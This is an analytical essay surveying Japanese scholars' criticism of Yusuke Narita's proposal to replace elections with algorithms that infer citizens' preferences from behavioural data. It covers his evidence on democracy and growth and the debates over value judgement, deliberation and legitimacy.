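# Japanese criticism of Yusuke Narita's proposal for algorithmic democracy

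## What does Narita propose, and on what evidence?

Yusuke Narita is a Japanese economist at Yale University who appears often in Japan's media. In July 2022 SB Creative published his first book as sole author, *22世紀の民主主義* (*Democracy in the 22nd Century*), which became a bestseller. In it he proposes to replace elections with algorithms that use data about citizens to infer what they want and choose policies to match. The subtitle translates as "Elections become algorithms and politicians become cats". Japanese political scientists, policy scholars, philosophers and journalists have criticized the book, some disputing his account of democracy's problems and others his solution.

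Narita's argument has four steps, one per chapter. He first argues that democracies have done badly this century, both in economic growth and in the Covid-19 pandemic. The policy scholar Kazuya Sugitani (2023), in his review *成田悠輔 著『22世紀の民主主義』*, points out that Narita blames the internet and social media rather than foolish voters, whom critics of democracy usually blame. In Narita's account, the internet and social media spread opinions in every direction and overwhelmed a system that still runs on elections.

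The second and third steps go back to an essay Narita published in August 2021 in the business daily Nihon Keizai Shimbun (the Nikkei). *The Future of Democracy* offered readers a choice between "struggle with democracy" and "flight from democracy". Struggle means reform, by guaranteeing re-election to politicians who hit targets such as GDP growth, paying them by results, or setting a retirement age. But the politicians who would have to pass such reforms won office under the present rules. Flight means leaving for a "democracy haven", a new state, perhaps floating on the high seas, that competes for citizens as tax havens compete for money. The essay ended there, with the winners gone and everyone else still living under elections. In the book Narita also rejects flight, because people who leave do nothing to repair what they left. The fourth chapter then proposes what the essay did not,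 a democracy without elections.

### How unconscious democracy would work

Narita calls the system unconscious democracy (無意識民主主義). Software would infer citizens' preferences, meaning what they want or would choose, from what they do, so they would not have to state them at a ballot box or anywhere else. In 2011 the philosopher Hiroki Azuma proposed a forerunner, General Will 2.0, which would read Rousseau's general will from the data people leave online.

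Much of the method in Narita's proposal comes from evidence-based policy, in which politics sets the goal and policy makers choose the means by their measured effects. In his introduction to the subject, *EBPM（エビデンスに基づく政策形成）入門*, Yoichi Sekizawa (2026) describes it as quality control, in which researchers test as rigorously as they can whether a policy causes its intended effect and policy makers act on the result. American researchers were running social experiments of this kind in the 1960s, the term appeared in Britain in the 1990s, and the Japanese government adopted the approach around 2016.

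Measured effects do not pick a policy by themselves. They need an objective function, the quantity an algorithm is set to maximise, including the weights it gives to different people and aims. A simple one has the form

W(p) = w₁y₁(p) + w₂y₂(p) + …

where p is a policy, each y is the policy's effect on one outcome, and each w is the weight on that outcome. Evidence-based policy, as usually practised, estimates the y's and takes the w's from politicians. Narita wants data to supply the w's too. He calls this evidence-based goal finding (エビデンスに基づく目的発見).

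Japan's pandemic restrictions are a good test case. Suppose a government is deciding whether to close restaurants for a month, and the best estimates (invented here) are that closure would prevent 500 deaths and cost the economy 1 trillion yen. The government should close them if it is willing to give up more than 2 billion yen to prevent one death, and keep them open if it is willing to give up only less. The estimates do not determine that threshold. In his 2023 talk *パンデミック政策におけるEBPM*, Taisuke Nakata, a University of Tokyo economist who supplied the government with infection simulations, recalls that officials often asked how restrictions would change infections, hospital beds and deaths. They hardly ever asked about the effects on the economy and society, and they did not ask how the best policy would change with the objective function.

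To decide whether to close restaurants, an unconscious democracy would first collect data on all sorts of everyday behaviour that new technology has made it possible to gather and analyse. Here that might mean phone locations, card payments, web searches and readings from fitness trackers. Software would then infer people's goals from how much income and company they give up to avoid infection, and from how they fare when restaurants shut. It would use these to estimate the trade-off between lives and livelihoods that the population seems to accept. It would also have to combine millions of people who differ, so somebody or something would have to set how much each of them counts. Finally, the algorithm would apply the inferred weights to the measured effects of earlier closures and pick the option with the highest score. If behaviour changed the next month, the weights would change too,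 and the restaurants might reopen without anyone having campaigned for it.

By this point a politician has nothing left to decide. Nobody has voted or had to engage in deliberation (熟議), in which people publicly give each other reasons and may change their minds. Sugitani explains that the subtitle mentions a cat because anyone, even a mascot, can hold a political office that demands no ability.

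Narita had developed the part about goals by 2019, three years before the book, when he published an article in the economics magazine 経済セミナー (*Keizai Seminar*, no. 707) under a title that translates as "Against 'Evidence-Based Policy'". According to Sugitani, Narita complained that shifting political wishes steer evidence-based policy as it now exists, so it ends up promoting the aims of those in power. The better the research, the better it serves whoever picked the goal. Narita's remedy in 2019 was "evidence-based goal formation", which the book develops into goal finding and "evidence-based value judgement". Sugitani, who doubts that evidence can settle questions such as whether to amend the constitution, finds the latter phrase hard to accept.

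Specialists in evidence-based policy mostly criticise a different fault, the distortion of evidence. Kazuo Yamaguchi (2023), in *政策にエビデンスが必要かどうかは国民が政策に何を求めるかによる*, lists among the obstacles "policy-based evidence making", in which politicians start from the policy and look for evidence to fit. Sekizawa (2026), in the seventh part of *EBPM（エビデンスに基づく政策形成）入門*, adds that ministries, the people who benefit from a programme and even researchers all have reason to inflate its measured effects. Both are writing about policy in general, not about Narita. Sekizawa wants conditions in which evaluators can be trusted, but that would not satisfy Narita, since even an honest evaluation takes its goal from a politician. Abolishing elections, as Narita proposes, would not solve Sekizawa's problem either, because civil servants, consultants and researchers are not elected and would still gain from a flattering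 result.

### The case against existing democracies

Narita supported his claim that democracy is failing with research he did with Ayumi Sudo, then a student at Yale. *Curse of Democracy* (April 2021) reported that more democratic countries had suffered larger GDP losses and more Covid-19 deaths in 2020. Narita and Sudo attributed this mainly to weaker and narrower containment measures at the start of the outbreak, rather than to delays in introducing them. An expanded version covered the whole period from 2001 and found that democracy had held back economic growth throughout by reducing investment and trade.

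In the Nikkei essay, Narita condensed this into two charts, which plot average growth from 2001 to 2019 and Covid-19 deaths per million against countries' democracy scores. He attributed the pattern to the kind of problems this century has brought. He argued that viruses, online information and the IT business explode at "superhuman speed and scale", and that governments that must first consult public opinion react too late.

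*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita 2025), a revision that appeared after the book, gives the most detailed figures. It measures democracy with the V-Dem research project's electoral democracy index, which scores countries on free association and expression, clean elections and suffrage. Narita compares 159 countries, whose economies grew by 3.8% a year on average between 2001 and 2019. A country that scored one standard deviation higher on the index, roughly the gap between Mexico and Denmark, grew 1.6 percentage points a year more slowly. He finds no such pattern for the 1980s and 1990s.

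This correlation could arise because something else makes countries both democratic and slow-growing. Narita therefore uses instrumental variables, which are factors that push a country towards or away from democracy and, if the method is to work, affect growth in no other way. One of his five is the death rate of European settlers in the colonial period. Where disease killed many settlers, Europeans tended to set up institutions for extracting resources rather than settle, and those countries are less democratic today. The others are population density in the 1500s, British legal origins, the share of people who speak a major Western European language, and the presence of certain crops and minerals. Narita uses such a factor to predict each country's level of democracy, then estimates how growth varies with the predicted level. The median result is that one standard deviation more democracy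 lowers growth by 2.2 points a year. That is a very large effect, bigger than the 1.8-point standard deviation of growth rates across the 159 countries.

### Replies from political scientists

The Nikkei essay drew immediate objections on social media, and political scientists responded within weeks. Kai Kajitani (2021) recounts the exchange in *政治制度と「文化」*, an essay on political institutions and culture. Masaaki Higashijima of Tohoku University replied in the Nikkei on 19 August, urging readers to doubt the premise that authoritarianism is superior. Susumu Annaka of Waseda University followed on 3 September on the website of the magazine *Chūō Kōron*.

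Kajitani agrees with the two critics that it is dangerous to announce the defeat of democracy from a correlation between two variables. This is a fair criticism of the newspaper charts, but the research behind them also uses instruments to estimate causation. One instrument is settler deaths centuries ago, which may have shaped schooling, trade or wealth as well as politics, and any of these could affect growth today. Poor countries have also been catching up with rich ones since about 2000, so an instrument that happens to identify poor countries will also identify fast-growing ones. Narita replies that the estimates barely change when he controls for initial GDP, or when he uses methods that allow for some invalid instruments. The five instruments also pass a statistical test of whether they agree with one another, but all of them relate in some way to European colonisation or influence,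 so they could share a flaw and still agree.

The result is also limited as a basis for reform because the main estimates compare countries that started out more democratic with countries that started out less so. When Narita looks at countries that became more democratic, he again finds slower growth, but he has too little data to call the link causal.

The two sides differ more in the period they choose than in their statistical techniques. In *民主主義は衆愚政治に陥りやすいのか？*, which does not mention Narita, Higashijima (2022) asks whether democracy tends towards mob rule and relies on a much longer record. He cites a meta-analysis of 188 papers and 2,047 regression models, which found that democracy had a positive effect on growth. The effect was clearer in recent studies with more credible methods. He and Annaka studied infant mortality in 172 countries from 1800 to 2015 and found that free elections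 led to gradual, lasting improvement.

None of this contradicts Narita directly. He grants that democracy used to help growth, and he borrowed the instruments of earlier studies to compare the centuries. A meta-analysis based largely on earlier decades cannot show that the relation has held since 2001. But two decades is a short time to judge a form of government obsolete, particularly if its benefits build up as slowly as the infant mortality figures suggest. Narita does report that the effect appears before, during and after the Great Recession and does not depend on China and the United States. Higashijima partly agrees with him about speed, citing a study of 69 countries in which the more democratic ones were more prone to financial crises, in part because checks and balances delayed the response.

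Data quality is the objection Narita has worked hardest to meet. Authoritarian governments can inflate their growth figures, as Higashijima stresses, so a positive effect of democracy is more convincing if it appears despite this. Narita responds with satellite measurements of light at night, which governments cannot easily falsify. Across 155 countries, again using the instruments, one standard deviation more democracy is associated with 2.3 points less annual growth in night light between 2001 and 2013. False GDP figures therefore do not seem to explain democracies' slower growth in those years.

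The Covid-19 figures are less reliable. Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, used data for more than 100 countries and found that authoritarian countries no longer reliably have fewer deaths once the regressions control for how openly governments publish data. More transparent countries report more deaths, which suggests that the low counts are more likely to come from manipulated data than from better containment. The paper appeared online two months before the Nikkei essay, so it cannot be a reply to it, and its abstract mentions only "some scholars" who think democracies are at a disadvantage. *コロナ・パンデミックと民主主義* (Annaka 2022), the summary of a talk on the same theme, does not name Narita either.

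Kajitani accepts the criticism but thinks much of Narita's argument survives it. Nobody knows how many deaths authoritarian governments hid. Transparency and democracy are also so closely correlated that it is hard to separate their effects in a regression. Open countries may report more deaths because they hide fewer, or because they failed to contain the virus. Kajitani adds that democracy is good at curbing the dangers that states create but not necessarily at handling a new disease, and that even the democracies that contained the virus had to restrict liberty severely for a time. He calls Narita's thesis naive and full of holes, but warns against dismissing it. Some other research is consistent with the thesis. According to an article on the website Transforming Society, countries with more democratic institutions had an estimated 71% more deaths per head in the first 100 days of the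 pandemic, after allowing for differences in exposure to the virus.

Researchers can avoid relying on false death counts by using excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would be expected from earlier years. Annaka reports that such analyses suggest deaths may even have been lower in democracies. Narita finds the opposite for 2020 to 2022, with 22.4 more excess deaths per 100,000 people for each standard deviation increase in democracy (standard error 8). His data end only weeks after China abandoned its zero-Covid controls in December 2022, so they miss much of the wave that followed. The Covid-19 evidence therefore remains disputed, but critics still need to explain Narita's result on growth.

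Even the growth result is weak support for the fourth step. No country in the data is governed by unconscious democracy, and the index combines elections with free speech and free association, so it cannot isolate the effect of elections. Narita also wrote in the Nikkei essay that growth was slowest where politics is most attentive to public opinion, yet unconscious democracy would attend to the public continuously. He can reply that wishes inferred from behaviour differ from the opinions people voice online, but the cross-country figures cannot test this.

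In the 2025 revision, Narita finds that democracy reduced income inequality and slowed the growth of carbon emissions and energy use, although life satisfaction also grew more slowly in democracies. He acknowledges that democracies may be giving up some average growth for equality and the environment. If so, part of the curse reflects different goals, and whether a slower-growing, more equal country has failed depends on how much weight each goal is given.

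## Can data decide what a society should want?

In an unconscious democracy, software would infer those weights. Sugitani, a specialist in evidence-based policy at Iwate Prefectural University's Faculty of Policy Studies, doubts that this can work for every political question. In 2022 he published a book on evidence-based policy whose title translates as "Does Policy Need Evidence?" According to a review by Satō of Fukuoka University, the book gives readers reasons not to answer with a simple yes. Sugitani's review of Narita appeared in 2023 in his faculty's journal, *総合政策* (*Journal of Policy Studies*).

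Sugitani's review is fairly generous. He credits Narita with solid references and data, and admits that most advocates of evidence-based policy have said little about politics and power. A society that took their principles to the limit might well look like the one Narita proposes. But Sugitani objects that some decisions should never be made that way.

### Article 9 of the constitution

Sugitani objects to "evidence-based value judgement", the part of the plan in which data show which judgements people prefer. Removing politicians is supposed to free policy from bias, and Narita seems to think that evidence-based policy works properly only then.

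Sugitani starts from the premise that some political questions depend on more than facts. His example is Article 9 of the constitution, in which Japan renounces war and undertakes not to maintain armed forces. Governments have long read it as permitting the Self-Defense Forces, and the Japanese have argued for decades about whether to revise it. They disagree partly about facts, such as how dangerous Japan's surroundings are, but also about what kind of country Japan should be, what ideals it should pursue and how to understand the last war. Evidence can help people judge the danger, but it cannot by itself settle whether to revise the article, because that also depends on which ideals Japan should adopt. Sugitani concludes that evidence can and should decide some policies but not others, however good the algorithm.

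Many writers on evidence-based policy would agree. Yamaguchi quotes the Cheshire Cat, who tells Alice that the way she ought to go depends on where she wants to get to. He adds that evidence-based policy has no destination of its own, so its users must choose one. The philosopher Julian Baggini, in *The Incoherence of Evidence Based Policy*, likewise holds that evidence cannot determine what the goal should be. Neither is writing about Narita, who could accept much of what they say. He wants to derive ideals from facts about people rather than facts about missiles or GDP, and researchers can measure what the Japanese think of Article 9.

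Sugitani anticipates the answer that a sophisticated algorithm could read people's preferences and decide for or against revising the constitution. He replies that opinion polls often find the two sides nearly even, and that a change in the international situation could shift opinion greatly. He asks whether it is realistic to change the constitution every time that happens.

A designer could answer this practical objection by having the algorithm average opinion over ten years, or leave the text alone until 60% of people wanted a change. Japan's constitution is similarly protected, since an amendment needs two-thirds of the members of each house of parliament and then a majority in a referendum. But whoever sets such a rule has to decide how strict it should be. A ten-year average gives little weight to people who have just reached adulthood, and a 60% threshold favours those who like the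 present text. Opinion data on Article 9 do not show how much of an advantage that group deserves. Sugitani's example therefore supports a stronger objection than his own. Even with perfect data on what everyone wanted, somebody would still have to decide what to do about the disagreement.

It is also hard to know what one person wants. In *Listen to the voices of citizens*, the legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya discusses what he calls "Database Politics", with Azuma's General Will 2.0 as his main example. He does not mention Narita. When fast-food chains ask customers what new products they would like, healthy food always ranks high, but it doesn't sell when the chains launch it. Supporters of Database Politics conclude that purchases reveal people's real wishes better than questionnaires do. That may be right for a restaurant planning its menu, but someone can buy a hamburger and still sincerely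 want a government that makes it easier to eat well. Sales figures and survey answers are both data, and a designer who treats one as the person's preference and the other as noise is making a value judgement.

Hardly any observable behaviour shows what people think about Article 9. Staying home to avoid infection reveals something about how a person weighs health against company, but card payments don't reveal anyone's views on the last war. Software would have to rely on what people read, search for and say, which would make it much more like the polls Sugitani describes.

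### One set of data, three decisions

An example with invented numbers shows how much remains to be decided after measurement. A government must choose among three policies for a population of 100, made up of a group of 60 and a group of 40. It knows exactly how much each person would gain from each policy.

| Policy | Gain for each of the sixty | Gain for each of the forty | Total gain | Smallest gain |
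|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 220 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 260 | 1 |

If the majority decides, the government adopts A, which gives the sixty the most. If it prioritizes whoever is worst off, it adopts B, where nobody gets less than 2. If it wants the largest total, it adopts C. The data are the same in all three cases, so the choice depends on the rule.

Even people who agree to add up everyone's gains can disagree about how to do it. Many economists think that an extra unit matters less to someone who already has a lot. One way to account for this is to count every doubling of a person's gain as equally valuable, which means adding up the logarithms of the gains instead of the gains themselves. The scores are then 65.9 for A, 69.3 for B and 64.4 for C, so C falls from first place to last.

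Data alone can't settle which rule serves the population best, because that comparison also needs a rule, and each rule does best by its own standard. Majority choice does best if the test is what most people would choose, because the sixty gain most from it. The rule that protects the worst-off does best if the test is the smallest gain, and adding up does best if the test is the total. Most reasonable rules would give the same answer if nearly everyone held the same view of fairness or wanted the same policy in the first place. Evidence-based goal finding is therefore most plausible where people hardly disagree, but they disagree sharply about Article 9.

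Nakata (2023) lists other choices that go into an objective function besides the relative importance of outcomes and how to aggregate across people who differ. They include how far to discount the future and what attitude to take to risk. In the restaurant example, suppose closure is equally likely to prevent 100 deaths or 900, so that 500 is the average, and the government would give up 1.5 billion yen to prevent one death. A government that goes by the average counts the deaths from staying open as a loss of 750 billion yen, less than the 1 trillion yen that closure costs, and keeps the restaurants open. A government that guards against the worst case counts a loss of 1.35 trillion yen and closes them, even though it puts the same value on a life and accepts the same estimates. As for the future, people who are not yet born leave no data, so nobody can infer from their behaviour how much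 they should count.

Economists have studied the general problem since 1951, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Wataru Toyokawa's essay on bees and collective decisions, *なぜミツバチは「集合愚」に陥らないのか？* (2026), draws on Arrow and Amartya Sen. It opens with another scene from Lewis Carroll, in which three characters at a trial give three different dates, and the jurors add them up and convert the answer into shillings and pence.

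Narita can partly avoid Arrow's result, which applies only to rankings. Data on behaviour might also show how strongly people feel, which would make it possible to compute something like the total in the table. But the total treats a unit of gain to one person as equal to a unit of gain to another, and behaviour does not show that they are equal. If software measured people's fear of infection by what they spend to avoid it, a slightly worried rich person could count for more than a terrified poor person. A designer could correct for income, but would first have to decide how large the correction should be.

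### Narita's answer

Narita's best defence starts from his 2019 complaint that evidence-based policy serves the goals of whoever is in power. Every government combines people's interests by some rule, but it seldom writes the rule down, and the officials whom Nakata advised did not ask about theirs. An algorithm needs an objective function, which a government could publish so that critics could recalculate the result with other weights. In that respect, unconscious democracy might leave fewer value choices hidden than a cabinet does. The objection is fair only if Narita presents the weights as something that software discovers, as his term "goal finding" suggests he does.

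Narita also answers the objection that any single measure of people's wishes will be skewed. According to notes on the book that a reader, Nishio, posted online, he would make elections one of many sources of data on public opinion instead of the only one, and would avoid depending on any single source. He compares this to ensemble learning, in which programmers combine the predictions of several models. The models make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, so the combination is often more accurate than the best single model. Similarly, older people are more likely to vote and younger people leave more traces online, so combining votes with online data might represent the population more fairly than using either alone.

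This would help a government learn what the sixty and the forty want, but not choose among A, B and C. Ensembles work because all the models estimate the same thing, and programmers can check the combined prediction against known answers. The two groups in the illustration want different things, rather than making different estimates of the same thing, and there is no record of correct decisions to check against. Someone must also decide what to do when the channels conflict, for instance when people vote for higher petrol taxes and then buy larger cars, and each added channel gives the designer another weight to set.

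Sugitani's line between questions that evidence can and cannot decide is therefore a little too neat. Ordinary policies involve values, just as constitutional ones do, but those values are easier to overlook because fewer people are arguing about them. Ohya thinks traffic data and simulations might settle whether to build a bridge better than elected politicians would, but even this seemingly technical decision can help sixty people and harm forty.

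### Nihilism and the satisfaction of preferences

Sugitani's other objection would apply even if Narita had a perfect rule for combining preferences. Sugitani draws on Nietzsche's idea of nihilism, the condition of a society that has lost God and, with God, the values it lived by. People in such a society no longer have occasion to ask what a good life is, so they settle for staying alive and satisfying one desire after another. Sugitani thinks only a nihilistic age could produce the ideal of a political system meant to detect everyone's preferences and act on them as fast as possible.

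Sugitani then argues that the system would deepen the nihilism it came from, because it reduces human thought and action to data. Researchers in such a society would look for inputs that reliably produce useful outputs and lose interest in truth or in why things happen. Questions about the meaning of life or the nature of a good society have no measurable output, so people would gradually lose the means of examining them. Drawing on the social thinker Keishi Saeki, Sugitani warns that people cannot bear this emptiness for long, and that nihilistic periods have often produced fanatical ideas and deranged religions.

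Much of this criticism applies equally to elections. Sugitani himself points out that Narita targets elections, not democracy, and that democracy in general treats the public's wanting something as justification enough, with no standard for judging whether it is good. An elected parliament can therefore also satisfy bad preferences, though more slowly. Sugitani accepts this and uses it against Narita, who rejects one proposed reform after another in the book because none is a fundamental solution. Sugitani argues that if the real problem is the nihilism within democracy, abolishing elections is not a fundamental solution either.

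That reply rebuts Narita's claim to have gone to the root of the problem, but it does not show that unconscious democracy would be worse than what Japan has now. That conclusion depends on Sugitani's further claim that the system would aggravate the symptoms. He supports this claim with a philosophical diagnosis, but gives no evidence that satisfying preferences faster makes people care less about how to live. They could still ask that question in schools, temples and families. Sugitani's suggested remedies include education, which an unconscious democracy could fund.

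He also underestimates what existing democracies can do about bad preferences. Constitutional rights stop majorities from doing some things they want, and Article 9 restrains a public that might one day want a war. Narita could write similar limits into his system, so that the algorithm maximised the objective function without violating certain rights. But someone would have to judge what people should not be able to get, however much they want it, and evidence-based goal finding does not allow for such a judgement.

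Ohya gives a better reason to think elections differ. He argues that behavioural data record choices among existing options, and that people may come to want something only after it exists. Many citizens of European countries opposed abolishing the death penalty when it happened, but now regard life without it as natural. Weights inferred before abolition would have counted abolition as a loss, while weights inferred a generation later would count it as a gain. Both sets could be accurate, and the data cannot be used to determine which generation's wishes should decide.

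Ohya thinks this is why voters give politicians a fairly free hand until the next election. Politicians can act as "normative entrepreneurs", who anticipate what citizens will later value. He admits that many entrepreneurs in business fail, and a politician with a free hand may also make choices that later generations regret. His argument shows only that elections leave room for a change that most people do not yet want.

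Narita could try to use experiments to explore policies that nobody had asked for. Oda (2020), in the profile *Yusuke Narita*, describes Narita's work on evaluating machine-learning systems such as bandit algorithms, which try out different options and learn from the results. A government could use a bandit algorithm to test such a policy, but the designers would have to define success before the test started. In a trial abolition of the death penalty, they would have to choose whether to judge success by the preferences people held at the beginning or at the end.

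## Is it still democracy without elections and deliberation?

Whichever they choose, some citizens will think the choice wrong. Defenders of elections claim that elections help make a decision legitimate, meaning that the people it governs have reason to accept it as binding even when they disagree with it. Elections do not guarantee right answers to such questions either.

Political theorists also use "legitimacy" in an empirical sense, to mean a lasting belief among the governed that they ought to obey. Ken Tsutsumibayashi of Keio University defines it this way in *Anticipated Technological Breakthroughs and Their Possible Impact on Democratic Legitimacy* (2023), an article about brain-reading technology rather than Narita's book. Following David Hume, he argues that the many are always stronger than the few who govern them, so even a despot depends on their opinion. Democracies build that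 opinion into their institutions, chiefly through elections. Narita would therefore need people to accept unconscious democracy, as well as to show that they had good reason to accept it.

An election campaign gives voters time to reflect and pushes politicians to explain their reasons, and voters can then remove a government. Japanese critics of government by data fear losing at least one of these benefits, though only some of the critics are responding to Narita.

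### Time to reflect

Narita faults elections partly for being slow, since they cannot register what people want in real time. In response, Sugitani asks whether slowness is only a defect. If a system continuously displayed everyone's wishes, it would show them changing from day to day, and the government might become unable to decide anything. He concedes that designers could perhaps avoid this by carefully choosing how much of public opinion to show, but he still doubts that it is good to display, add up and satisfy preferences immediately.

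The practical worry is easier to answer, because Narita's system need not change policy often just because it measures opinion often. Suppose that closing or reopening restaurants costs 50 billion yen each time in spoiled stock and rehiring, and that shifts in public opinion make closure look 20 billion yen better one week and 20 billion yen worse the next. An algorithm that left out the cost of switching would reverse the policy every week, spending 50 billion yen each time to gain 20 billion. If it included that cost, it would leave the restaurants as they were until opinion moved further or settled.

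Sugitani's doubt about the premise is harder to answer, because averaging snap reactions over thirty days makes a decision steadier but not more considered. People who spent that month listening to nurses and restaurant owners might end up wanting something that none of them wanted on any of the thirty days. This matters for legitimacy because people on the losing side have some reason to put up with a decision that the country has thought about and settled. If it only reflects the mood of the day, they may as well ignore it and wait for the mood to change.

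Elections don't guarantee reflection either. Someone can choose a party on a whim, and the country may live with the result for years. Narita argues that when a virus is spreading, a government that waits for considered opinion may act too late. Sugitani's objection is therefore much stronger for constitutional amendments than for restaurant closures.

### Azuma and the general will

Sugitani supports his doubt with a remark by Azuma. He thinks Azuma's General Will 2.0 is the first idea that philosophically minded readers will recall when they read Narita, who admits that his proposal is not very new. Rousseau distinguished the general will, the will of a society as a whole, from the particular wishes of its members. Azuma took the idea literally. According to *東浩紀の新しい書籍『一般意志2.0 ルソー、フロイト、グーグル』*, an architecturephoto.net notice of his 2011 book, he wanted to make people's unconscious visible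 and have politics reflect it. The notice also questions the common belief that more debate about a problem makes the outcome more democratic.

Sugitani finds Narita's scheme extremely similar to Azuma's. Azuma had given up on repairing democracy through better deliberation and looked to databases such as Google's. The main difference Sugitani sees is that Narita spends more pages on data science and fewer on philosophy. But the schemes also differ in the role they give politicians. Azuma's book imagines a screen in parliament that shows the general will, and politicians can still argue about what it shows and decide against it. Narita would also measure the general will, but would do without the politicians. According to the notes *Can democracy "really" be updated?* (2024), the engineer Daisuke Katsura was reminded of Azuma's screen while preparing for a public discussion with him in September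 2024, and compared it to broad listening, the use of software to summarise very many people's opinions for decision makers.

By 2019 Azuma seemed less sure even of the screen. In a published conversation with Akinaka Senzaki and Keishi Saeki, he said that if social media and big data could measure everyone's will in real time, the substance of democracy would have to change. He added that the general will would become unstable, and the nation would hold one opinion today and another tomorrow. Sugitani takes this as a sign that Azuma had turned against real-time measurement, but admits that the conversation does not make Azuma's reasons clear. Narita, whose book appeared three years later, could agree with Azuma's first point, since he too thinks technology requires a different kind of democracy.

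Tsutsumibayashi quotes a passage from *The Social Contract* in which the sovereign people may want today what a certain man wants, but cannot promise to want whatever he wants tomorrow. A people that simply promises to obey ceases to be a people. On this view, a will that changes overnight is still a general will, and a government with a four-year mandate is more suspect than one that follows public opinion daily. But Rousseau also expected the people to do the willing themselves, and they have not yet done so when software predicts what they will want tomorrow, even if the prediction is correct.

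### Correctability and vagueness

In 2023 Azuma published *訂正可能性の哲学* (*The Philosophy of Correctability*). Correctability (訂正可能性) is his term for a community's capacity to revise its own rules and past decisions. One question at the 2024 event was why his argument had changed since *General Will 2.0*.

Azuma gave at least part of an answer in posts after the event, which Nishio collected. He suspects that "democracy" and "deliberation" are too vague to give engineers the goals they need. He thinks more research could not remove this vagueness, because it is inherent in the concepts. He concludes that technology cannot improve democracy and can only make the vagueness easier to see, which he thinks is no bad thing. He says he had wanted to convey this in the 2023 book. Katsura had illustrated the vagueness at the event by listing at least six things that people in Japan mean by "digital democracy".

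People disagree about what democracy means, which is a problem for anyone who wants to automate it, because an algorithm needs an exact objective function. A designer can choose one definition, perhaps that policy should match the average citizen's inferred wishes, and write software to optimize for it. Citizens who think democracy also means protecting minorities, or having a say, will then be governed by a definition they don't share. Citizens can use an elected parliament without settling that disagreement.

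But Azuma goes too far when he concludes that technology cannot improve democracy. Health is a vague concept too, and medicine improves it. The secret ballot made elections better by protecting voters from landlords and employers, and reformers did not have to define democracy first. People can identify and correct particular faults even when their goal is vague, but they cannot calculate a maximum, as Narita's algorithm has to do.

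### The exchange of reasons

Narita thinks deliberation is unnecessary because the data already contain what people want. One argument for keeping it is that it gives people reasons they can challenge when a decision goes against them. If a minister closes restaurants because infections spread at dinner, an owner can produce evidence that they spread mostly at home. But if an algorithm closes them because it infers that people now put more weight on avoiding infection, she can check the arithmetic, but there is no claim about her restaurant for her to refute.

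Deliberation also gives people a chance to decide which of their own desires should count. Tsutsumibayashi belongs to a group of researchers, mostly lawyers, who discuss devices that connect brains to machines. They ask who would be responsible if a person felt an urge to hit someone, which they would normally restrain, and a robotic arm carried it out before they had consciously decided. Law and ethics hold people responsible for what they say and do, not for impulses they reject.

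The case does not apply exactly to Narita's proposal, which relies mainly on behaviour. People who buy a hamburger have acted on their desire as well as felt it. But like Ohya's fast-food customers, they may not want public policy to serve that desire, and without deliberation they have no occasion to say so.

Narita could fairly reply that real deliberation falls far short of the ideal. Confident people with free time do most of the talking, whereas behavioural data include people who would never speak at a meeting. This is a good argument for consulting such data before a debate, but a weaker one for abolishing the debate, because the quiet people would still have no chance to object to what the software inferred about them.

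### The man who insists that two plus two is five

Azuma is now more concerned about people who reject the whole system. In March 2026 he discussed technology and democracy with Audrey Tang, a former member of Taiwan's cabinet, at Japan's ZEN University. The published dialogue shows Azuma's current view of the subject in general and is not a reply to Narita.

Azuma recalls the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who lives in an age that expects reason to perfect society and who insists that two plus two is five. Azuma sees human vitality in this insistence. He argues that even if an AI gives the right answer and most people agree with it, some will find that suffocating and want to change it, and politics must have room for them. He complains that much of the technology that supports democracy still mainly helps those willing to believe that two plus two is four.

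An unconscious democracy would have trouble detecting a man who objects to having software infer what he wants. He shops, travels and sleeps much like his neighbours, so the software would infer that he wants roughly what they want. If he objects online, his protest becomes more data, and the algorithm can respond only by adjusting a policy.

Elections suit the man in Azuma's example well, because he can vote for a hopeless candidate or spoil his ballot without explaining why. Deliberation suits him less, because participants are expected to give reasons and he refuses to. The example is therefore a better defence of voting than of the public reasoning that many democratic theorists value. It does not show that he should get his way, and in elections he usually won't, but he can take part without first accepting anyone's account of what he wants.

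Tang worries that a system that optimises some measure will label anyone who can't help raise the score as noise, and eventually filter them out. Tang would rather have democracies look for decisions that are "good enough" and leave room for disagreement and correction. Azuma agrees, and compares optimisation to what nineteenth-century Marxists called alienation, in which systems that people have made come to dominate them. He worries most that people are already distorting how they express themselves so that AI can process them more easily.

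Narita's objective function need not ignore minorities, since a designer can give extra weight to the worst off. Azuma's last point is harder for Narita to answer. People who knew that their movements and purchases determined policy would have a reason to change their behaviour to influence it. Someone who wanted the restaurants open might go out to dinner when he would rather stay at home. His behaviour would then be a kind of vote, but a burdensome one that he could not cast in secret. The data would also no longer reveal people's unconscious wishes, which was the data's only advantage over a ballot.

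Azuma also distinguishes using technology to extend one's abilities from delegating to it. Tang read one of his books with the help of a language model, which Azuma regards as extension. Having an AI read the book instead would be delegation. Tang compares delegation to sending a robot to the gym to lift weights while its owner's muscles waste away. Unconscious democracy delegates almost everything, but voters delegate too, and few of them read the bills that parliament passes. The difference is that voters can vote out a representative who does the job badly.

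### The power to remove and correct rulers

In a lecture to business leaders in July 2025, published as *民主主義はどこへ向かうのか* (Uno 2026), Shigeki Uno, a historian of political thought at the University of Tokyo, describes democracy as a system of participation and responsibility. The citizens of ancient Greek cities took part in decisions and therefore answered for the results. Uno does not discuss Narita, but his account is a useful test of Narita's claim that a democracy can do without elections.

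Uno values democracy for its openness, for the sense of involvement it gives people, and for making them responsible for their judgements. He admits that democracies make bad decisions, but if the process was open, people can go back and find out why they went wrong. He also cites Tocqueville's view that democracy draws out the energy of people who feel that they run their own society. A brilliant dictator might decide faster, but everybody else would be almost entirely passive.

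Unconscious democracy could be open if the government published the objective function and the data behind it. On participation, Narita can point out that nearly everyone leaves data, while about half of Japan's electorate does not vote, as Uno acknowledges. But people can leave data without knowing that a decision is being made, so they have no more sense of involvement than the subjects of Uno's dictator. The proposal is weakest on responsibility, because a cat cannot answer for a failed policy and citizens who never chose the policy have little reason to regard the failure as their own. Uno thinks this problem is already too common in existing democracies, where people have to bear the consequences of choices they had no part in.

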